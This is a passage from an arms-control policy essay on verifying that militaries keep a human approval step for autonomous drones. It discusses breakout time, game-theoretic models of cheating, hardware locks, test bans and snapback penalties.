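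Governments could also invite observers to exercises, as European countries already do for conventional forces. An observer could ask the crew to cut a boat's radio link, then watch whether the boat still fired at a decoy. If it held fire, the observer would know that the boat had a mode in which it waited for a person, but not whether that was its only mode.

Exercises may be more useful for discovering secret programmes. Gubrud and Altmann expected powerful autonomous weapons to need so much testing that a government would struggle to hide it. This is plausible for a swarm built to attack warships, but less so for small quadcopters if ten of them could fly a combat mission that stayed out of the news for two years.

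Intelligence agencies can monitor a country without its permission. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, suggests looking first at how weapons behave in combat. Responses too fast for a person can be evidence of autonomy, and so can the number of drones. If 300 drones change direction separately in response to events, and the force is known to have only 20 operators, software is probably making many of the decisions. But a large formation that follows a programmed route proves very little, because the software may only be navigating.

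Captured drones provide better evidence. A drone with no means of receiving commands almost certainly acted by itself, while one without a chip suited to AI probably didn't. Most military drones will have both a receiver and a capable chip, so their hardware won't show who made the decision. They may also encrypt their data or destroy themselves. Agencies could look for further evidence in intercepted orders, training manuals and the way units organise their operators.

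Such evidence rarely settles a dispute by itself. In 2021 a United Nations report alleged that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone had hunted down retreating soldiers in Libya. The head of Turkey's defence industry agency denied that anyone had used the drone this way, but acknowledged that Turkish systems had the necessary technology. A glass-box record could have helped resolve the disagreement if the drone had carried a box and its operators had been willing to release the record.

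Intelligence and secure records would therefore work best together. An intelligence agency might notice a suspiciously fast reply to an attack, and the inspectorate could then ask for the record of that engagement. Intelligence agencies have similarly helped nuclear inspectors by identifying undeclared military sites for them to investigate. An agency can also detect attacks by unregistered weapons, for which the inspectorate would have no record.

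### Bans that nobody checks

*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, for Uppsala University) examined 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40% had no oversight, which was the most common arrangement. The others ranged from only letting members raise concerns, through requiring countries to report on themselves, to having independent inspections.

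The figure comes from a two-day research event. The researchers counted agreements, so a minor declaration has the same weight as a treaty covering thousands of nuclear warheads, though a heading in the article applies the figure to "all regulated weapons". They recorded what the agreements provide for, not whether countries obeyed them.

New agreements with independent verification have become rarer. Wan and colleagues counted 17 in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s, including New START, which has since expired. The researchers conclude that governments accept inspectors when they trust each other and both feel very vulnerable, a combination that is hard to create deliberately.

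States obey some weapons bans without inspectors. Gubrud and Altmann note that states regularly respect the prohibitions on expanding "dumdum" bullets, on weapons whose fragments X-rays cannot detect, and on lasers designed to blind people. But the Biological Weapons Convention, which also has no formal verification, is notorious for violations. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran a huge secret weapons programme.

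One likely reason for the difference is that the three weapons in Gubrud and Altmann's examples offer only a small military advantage. Their use also leaves evidence, since a surgeon can recognise the wound from an expanding bullet, and a soldier blinded by a laser can describe what happened. By contrast, a biological weapons programme can stay hidden in laboratories that look civilian, and its owner may expect a decisive advantage from it.

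Autonomous weapons are more like biological weapons in both respects. A missile does the same damage to a ship whether a person or a computer chose the target, and in a fast battle the side that doesn't wait for human approval may win. Skipping approval gives much less advantage on a peacetime patrol, so governments might keep an unverified promise there for years. They would have the most reason to break it at the start of a war, when inspectors would be least able to find out.

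## Breakout time when full autonomy is a software change away

A government may keep a promise of human approval in peacetime and still plan to drop it on the first day of a war. Its rival therefore needs to know the breakout time, which is arms controllers' term for how long a country that has kept the rules would need to acquire a militarily useful amount of what they forbid. For a drone that already finds and follows its own targets, removing the need for human approval may take only seconds.

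### Twelve months for a bomb

The term "breakout time" comes from nuclear weapons policy, where it usually means the time a country needs to produce enough nuclear material for one bomb. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program* (2020) gives an estimate of two to three months for Iran before an interim agreement in 2013. The 2015 nuclear deal lengthened this to about 12 months by limiting Iran's uranium and centrifuges. By June 2020, after the United States had left the deal and Iran had begun to exceed the limits, the estimate had fallen to three to six months.

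Breakout time matters because other countries have to act before it runs out. The Washington Institute, a think tank on Middle East policy, defines breakout as reaching the capability before diplomatic pressure or military action can stop it. If breakout takes 12 months and other countries take one month to detect it, they have 11 months left to respond.

Nuclear inspectors plan around the same idea. The IAEA, the UN's nuclear watchdog, estimates that a well-prepared country would need 7 to 10 days to turn highly enriched uranium metal into bomb parts, and 3 to 12 months if it started with low-enriched uranium. The agency uses these estimates to decide how quickly it has to detect missing material.

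A country can also do most of the work toward a bomb without building one. Enriching uranium to 20% takes about 90% of the effort needed to reach weapons grade. Similarly, a drone that finds a target, tracks it, ranks it above the others and then waits for a person to say "go" already does most of what a fully autonomous drone would do.

### Seconds or years?

Gubrud and Altmann wrote in 2013 that turning such a drone into a fully autonomous weapon could be as simple as "throwing a (software) switch". They saw a significant risk that governments would secretly prepare this option for weapons they had declared to be under human control. Altmann later added that even if inspectors found no such option, a government could upload a new version of the software soon after they left, much as a crew can restore a missile's old targets.

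On this view, a rival has no time to respond before the switch to full autonomy is complete. If a navy can switch its whole fleet in six hours and its rival needs two days from the start of the switch to notice, the rival finds out 42 hours after the switch is finished.

The main reason to doubt this is that a powerful autonomous weapon needs testing, which Gubrud and Altmann thought would be hard to hide. Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, argued in 2026 that armed forces gain an advantage from a technology mostly by building it into their training, doctrine and routines, and that they take years to absorb AI. It made this argument about AI and nuclear risk, to show that agreements would not go out of date immediately, but the point applies here too. A commander who has never worked with drones that fire by themselves doesn't know how close to send friendly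 ships, or how to call off an attack that is going wrong.

Breakout time depends largely on what the agreement forbids. If it bans only the use of full autonomy, a country can develop, test and train with the software while complying, and breakout takes only as long as switching to it. If the agreement also bans testing and training, a country that has complied must do both before it can rely on fully autonomous weapons.

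Even under the stricter agreement, the armed forces learn something about how a machine would perform alone each time an operator approves or rejects its recommendation. If operators rejected 20 of the last 10,000 recommendations, the government knows roughly how often its crews disagree with the machine, without having fired a single shot autonomously. It learns less about how its drones would behave at full speed against an enemy's drones, and operators who defer to the machine will approve some of its mistakes. Still, years of lawful operation could shorten breakout time considerably.

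How much testing a government needs also depends on how many mistakes it will accept. DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026) reported that a Russian drone chose its own target on 6 July and killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. A government that is losing a war, or cares little whom its drones kill, may use a system that a more careful government would keep testing for another year.

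### One drone or a whole force

Much of the disagreement disappears if one weapon's breakout is kept apart from a force's. No country has published figures, so the times below are rough guesses:

| What a government has to do | One drone | Several hundred drones |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the approval step | Seconds, if the software is on board | Hours or days |
| Check that the drones pick the right targets | A few flights, or none | Months of trials |
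| Stop them attacking friendly forces | Little | Months of large exercises |
| Write new orders and train commanders | A short briefing | Months or years |

Nuclear analysts make a similar distinction. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Iranian Breakout Timeline Now at Zero* describes a point at which Iran could have had enough highly enriched uranium for two weapons within a month but would still have had to build them. Former American officials have said that building them might take about a year, according to the Arms Control Association. The association considered a single untested bomb of little value, because it would not deter anyone and Iran would still face the consequences of breaking out. Iran Watch's *Iran's Nuclear Timetable* assumes that Iran would try to build at least five warheads, its goal when it began work on nuclear weapons decades ago.

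The comparison is less reassuring for drones. A handful of autonomous drones will not defeat a navy, so a government that wants to win by cheating has to prepare a whole force, which gives its rival some chance of noticing. But one drone can start a flash war, and the long time needed to prepare a force does not prevent that. A local commander who isn't trying to win anything can break out in seconds by turning off the approval step on a single patrol boat because the radio link is unreliable.

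### How long can cheating go unnoticed?

Rivals who meet repeatedly can punish cheating, which is impossible in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Whether the threat of punishment deters cheating depends on how long the cheater can profit before being punished.

In this version of the prisoner's dilemma about speed, the two sides play every month with the same payoffs as before. Each gets *R* = 3 (the reward) when both wait for human approval. A side that secretly stops waiting gets *T* = 5 (the temptation) while its rival still waits. When neither waits, each gets *P* = 1 (the punishment). A government values a payoff one month away at δ times the same payoff today, so if δ is 0.9, a payoff of 10 next month is worth 9 now.

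If both sides keep the agreement for ever, each receives *R* every month, which is worth

*R* ÷ (1 − δ).

A cheat instead collects *T* for *k* months, until the rival has noticed and stopped waiting too. After that both get *P* for ever. This is worth

[*T*(1 − δᵏ) + *P*δᵏ] ÷ (1 − δ).

Keeping the agreement is at least as good when *R* ≥ *T* − δᵏ(*T* − *P*), or

δᵏ ≥ (*T* − *R*) ÷ (*T* − *P*).

The top of the fraction is what a cheat gains each month before the rival responds, and the bottom is how far the cheat's payoff falls after the response. With these numbers the fraction is 2 ÷ 4, or 0.5. Since 0.9⁶ is about 0.53 and 0.9⁷ about 0.48, *k* can be at most 6. Keeping the agreement is worth 30 in total, compared with 28.7 for cheating that goes undetected for six months and 30.9 for seven.

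The six-month limit is sensitive to the assumptions. A government that expects to fall from power, or fears a war next month, cares less about the future. If δ is 0.6, it will cheat unless its rival responds within one month. The calculation also assumes that the rival never returns to the agreement. If the rival returns after a year, the limit drops from six months to five. If the temptation is above 21, the government gains by cheating even when its rival responds after one month.

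The condition best fits recurring low-level contests, such as patrols that shoot down each other's drones every few weeks. Each violation brings a small gain and leaves some evidence, such as a response too fast for a person to have made. On a patrol where nobody fires, an autonomous setting might stay hidden for years, but it would give its owner very little advantage in that time.

### When nobody gets a second round

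The condition fails if one undetected use wins the war, because the loser can't punish the cheater. The cheater then receives 5 every month forever, instead of the 3 it would have received by keeping the agreement. This is true for any value of δ, even if the violation is detected a minute later.

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) found the same difficulty in a larger setting when they asked how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. States normally hold each other to their promises through repeated dealings, which works only if they will have later chances to punish a broken promise. A state with a decisive advantage could stop caring what the others did. Making sacrifices beforehand to show good faith doesn't solve this, since an aggressive state would willingly make them too if they kept its rivals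 calm until it was ready.

A fast drone attack would rarely be decisive between nuclear powers. Patell and Guest doubt that even very powerful AI would provide a decisive advantage, because the attacker would have to reduce the expected damage from retaliation to a level it could bear. A country that lost a fleet in ten minutes could still retaliate with its submarines. The danger is greater for a country without nuclear weapons, and in limited wars over an island or a strait, where the first hour might settle who holds the territory and neither side would use nuclear weapons to reverse the outcome.

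### A response window that shrinks

The time available to respond to cheating can also shrink while both sides obey an agreement. Gan (2026) modelled this in *Agreements Have a Clock* for a very different kind of agreement, a pause in the development of the most advanced AI. The model does not include weapons or a human approval step.

In Gan's main example, one country is six months ahead of another when both stop research. Both keep installing computers, doubling their computing power every six months. If the trailing country secretly resumes work on the first day, it needs 12 months to catch up. This is longer than the original six-month gap because the country learns partly from the leader's existing work and has less left to learn from it as it gets closer. If it waits until month 24, it has 16 times as much computing power and needs only 5.74 months, although the gap between the two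 countries' AI has not changed.

Gan calls this time the response window. It starts when the cheating starts, so the other country must discover the violation and react before it ends. The shorter the window, the harder the inspectors have to look. If they make *m* discoveries a month on average, the probability that they catch a cheat within *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*).

In the example, each country values cooperation at 2.5, a successful breakout at 3.2 and an open race at 1. A country that cheats and is caught in time ends up in the race. Cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of being caught reaches about 32%, which requires *mw* to be at least 0.383, where *m* is the monthly rate of discovery and *w* is the window in months. Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27*m*, and neither will accept a loss greater than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating instead of racing. That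 limits *m* to 0.0556, or one discovery every 18 months. Both conditions can hold only if the window is at least 6.89 months.

| Months into the pause | Response window, months | Discoveries needed per month | Value of cooperating after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

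Cooperation can be sustained only until month 18.9. At month 24 inspectors could still deter cheating, but each country would be better off racing than paying for them. Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to month 31.8, and doubling it prevents an agreement from the start. If a country needs two months to restart its own research after discovering that its rival has cheated, cooperation can last only until month 10.9.

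The date is much less reliable than the mechanism. Gan chose the national payoffs and the monitoring cost for illustration. If computing power doubles every three months instead of six, cooperation ends at month 10.9. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader and learns nothing from the leader, it catches up in 4.4 months, and no agreement is possible at the original monitoring cost. The example also assumes that the follower always has 12 months to respond to a breakout by the leader. If that window also shrinks, cooperation can end at month 12.4.

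Another assumption is that a country loses something decisive as soon as its rival passes the level at which the country paused. In Gan's simulation, a follower that overtakes a leader paused for the full 36 months still reaches the final stage of AI development second, so its cheating would have achieved nothing if only finishing first mattered. The monitoring cost also leaves out the danger that inspectors learn too much, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle to arms control.

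Permitted activity can also shorten breakout time for autonomous weapons. An agreement on human approval would probably let both sides build more drones, improve their target recognition and collect records of what operators approved. A force that needed a year of preparation when its government signed might need only a week five years later, without having violated the agreement. Negotiators could plan for this by scheduling reviews and tightening inspections as the technology improves.

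More inspection cannot make up for how quickly a software change allows breakout. With Gan's payoffs, deterring a breakout that succeeds within a day would take about 11.5 discoveries a month, roughly 200 times as many as either country would pay for. Governments would do better to make breakout slower or less rewarding.

### Locks that take time to remove

Putting the approval step in hardware is one way to slow breakout. A drone's firing circuit could stay open until it receives a code from an operator's physical key, so that new software alone could not close it. Patell and Guest cite a precedent in permissive action links, the locks that stop anyone from firing a nuclear weapon without authorisation. But those locks restrain individuals, and the government that installed them can unlock them at any time. Similar locks on drones would still stop the local commander with the unreliable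 radio, which is valuable in itself.

A lock restrains a government only if it is slow to remove. Suppose replacing it takes two hours per drone. A force with 600 drones and 40 technicians would need 30 hours, or three ten-hour days. Inspectors who checked the seals on a few drones each month might notice if the work had begun. A government could still hide a stock of drones without locks, or buy spare circuit boards and wait for a crisis. Locks that take days to remove also give both sides a reason to start removing them early when relations worsen, which is the same race that critics of de-alerting fear.

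A simpler lock would depend on location. Patell and Guest point out that a weapon can determine where it is more easily than whether its side has been attacked. A drone might be programmed not to fire anywhere in a disputed strait unless an operator approved. An enemy could feed it a false position, and its owner could still change the map, but inspectors would have a narrower claim to check.

### Banning the tests

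A ban on testing full autonomy would make a government less confident that switching to it would work. Similarly, the Arms Control Association argues that Iran would have to rely entirely on one untried design if it didn't test a nuclear weapon, and that a test would almost certainly be detected. An international network of sensors monitors for nuclear explosions. No comparable network exists for drones, and from a distance an attack on a target barge looks the same whether or not a person approved it.

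Some testing would still be visible. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, reported that a Swedish drone chose and struck a target within a map drawn by a person. A government that had signed a ban would try to keep such flights out of the news, but this gets harder as they grow into exercises with hundreds of drones. Gubrud and Altmann also propose requiring soldiers and citizens to refuse to take part in violations and to report them. That could work in a country with a free press but much less well elsewhere, so the ban might constrain one side more than the other.

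Developers are also trying to reduce the number of tests they need. *Anduril nears first drone wingman flight, promises early autonomy* (Losey, 2025) reports that Anduril, an American arms company, said flying its new combat drone semi-autonomously from the start would let it "leapfrog" parts of the process. This is a company's claim about flying, which is easier than choosing whom to attack. But simulation and lawful operation can replace some of the trials that inspectors would look for, and countries at war are already testing in combat. A test ban would probably add months to the breakout time of a large force but almost nothing to that of a single drone.

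### Surviving a fast first strike

Defences can reduce what a country gains by cheating, however quickly it breaks out. With the payoffs used so far, a surprise attack is worth 5 a month if it wins outright and 1 if it fails, while restraint is worth 3, so attacking is better than restraint only if it succeeds more than half the time. A country may be able to lower its rival's chance of success below half by spreading its aircraft over more bases, keeping some ships out of range and protecting its command posts.

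This is Schelling's remedy again, and it works whether or not the rival has switched its software to full autonomy. But it is expensive, and some places are hard to defend. A small island garrison within range of a thousand drones may not survive the first hour, no matter how much it spends on defense.

Patell and Guest discuss a more ambitious idea, "active shields", which are weapons that can fire only after an enemy has attacked. If most of a country's forces worked this way, its rivals would have little reason to fear a surprise attack. But the rivals would have to be sure that nobody could remove the restriction, that the country had no large unrestricted force elsewhere, and that it could not trick its own weapons into detecting a false attack. An enemy might also trick the weapons into missing a real one. Active shields would not prevent a flash war either, because a mistaken shot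 would count as an attack.

### Answering in kind

Each side could also threaten to stop requiring human approval if the other did. This is the punishment in the repeated game, and it deters only if the rival believes it. In Gan's example the threat is believable because returning to the race has a payoff of 1, while waiting as the other side advances has a payoff of 0.6. If racing were dangerous enough, a government that discovered cheating might prefer to do nothing, and its rival would know this. This applies to a government that thinks two fully automated fleets would probably start a nuclear war.

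The promise conflicts with the other remedies because answering quickly requires tested software, trained crews and drones without slow locks, the same preparations that make cheating easy. If two countries both keep these preparations, each can respond within hours, but breakout also takes only hours. Giving them up would leave both countries more time to react but fewer means of responding. This seems safer when a surprise attack could be decisive, provided that each side has a good chance of seeing the other's preparations. If neither can see them, a ready response may be the only deterrent.

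Suspension could also be automatic. Under the 2015 deal with Iran, any member could report a serious violation, and UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them off. Patell and Guest use this "snapback" as a model for penalties that need no agreement at the time. Britain, France and Germany triggered it in August 2025, and the sanctions came back a month later. That is quick for diplomacy but too slow to help in a battle. A much faster trigger would leave no time to check the evidence. If a jammed radio looked like cheating, the trigger would end the requirement for human approval on both sides in the middle of a crisis.

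Treaties usually require notice before a country withdraws. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers how long the notice period should be for a limit on AI development, and compares it with the time a rival would need to build a large data centre, which has taken as little as four months. A country leaving an agreement on human approval has nothing to build. Three months' notice would delay only a government that respected it, because one planning an attack would switch to full autonomy without waiting.

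A milder form of suspension might avoid some of these dangers. If a rival's boats fired without approval in one strait, the other side could suspend its own restraint for 30 days, only in that strait and only for that type of boat. A cheating rival would lose its local advantage, and a mistaken accusation would do less damage. But a local response would not deter a government that expected to win the whole war in the first hour.
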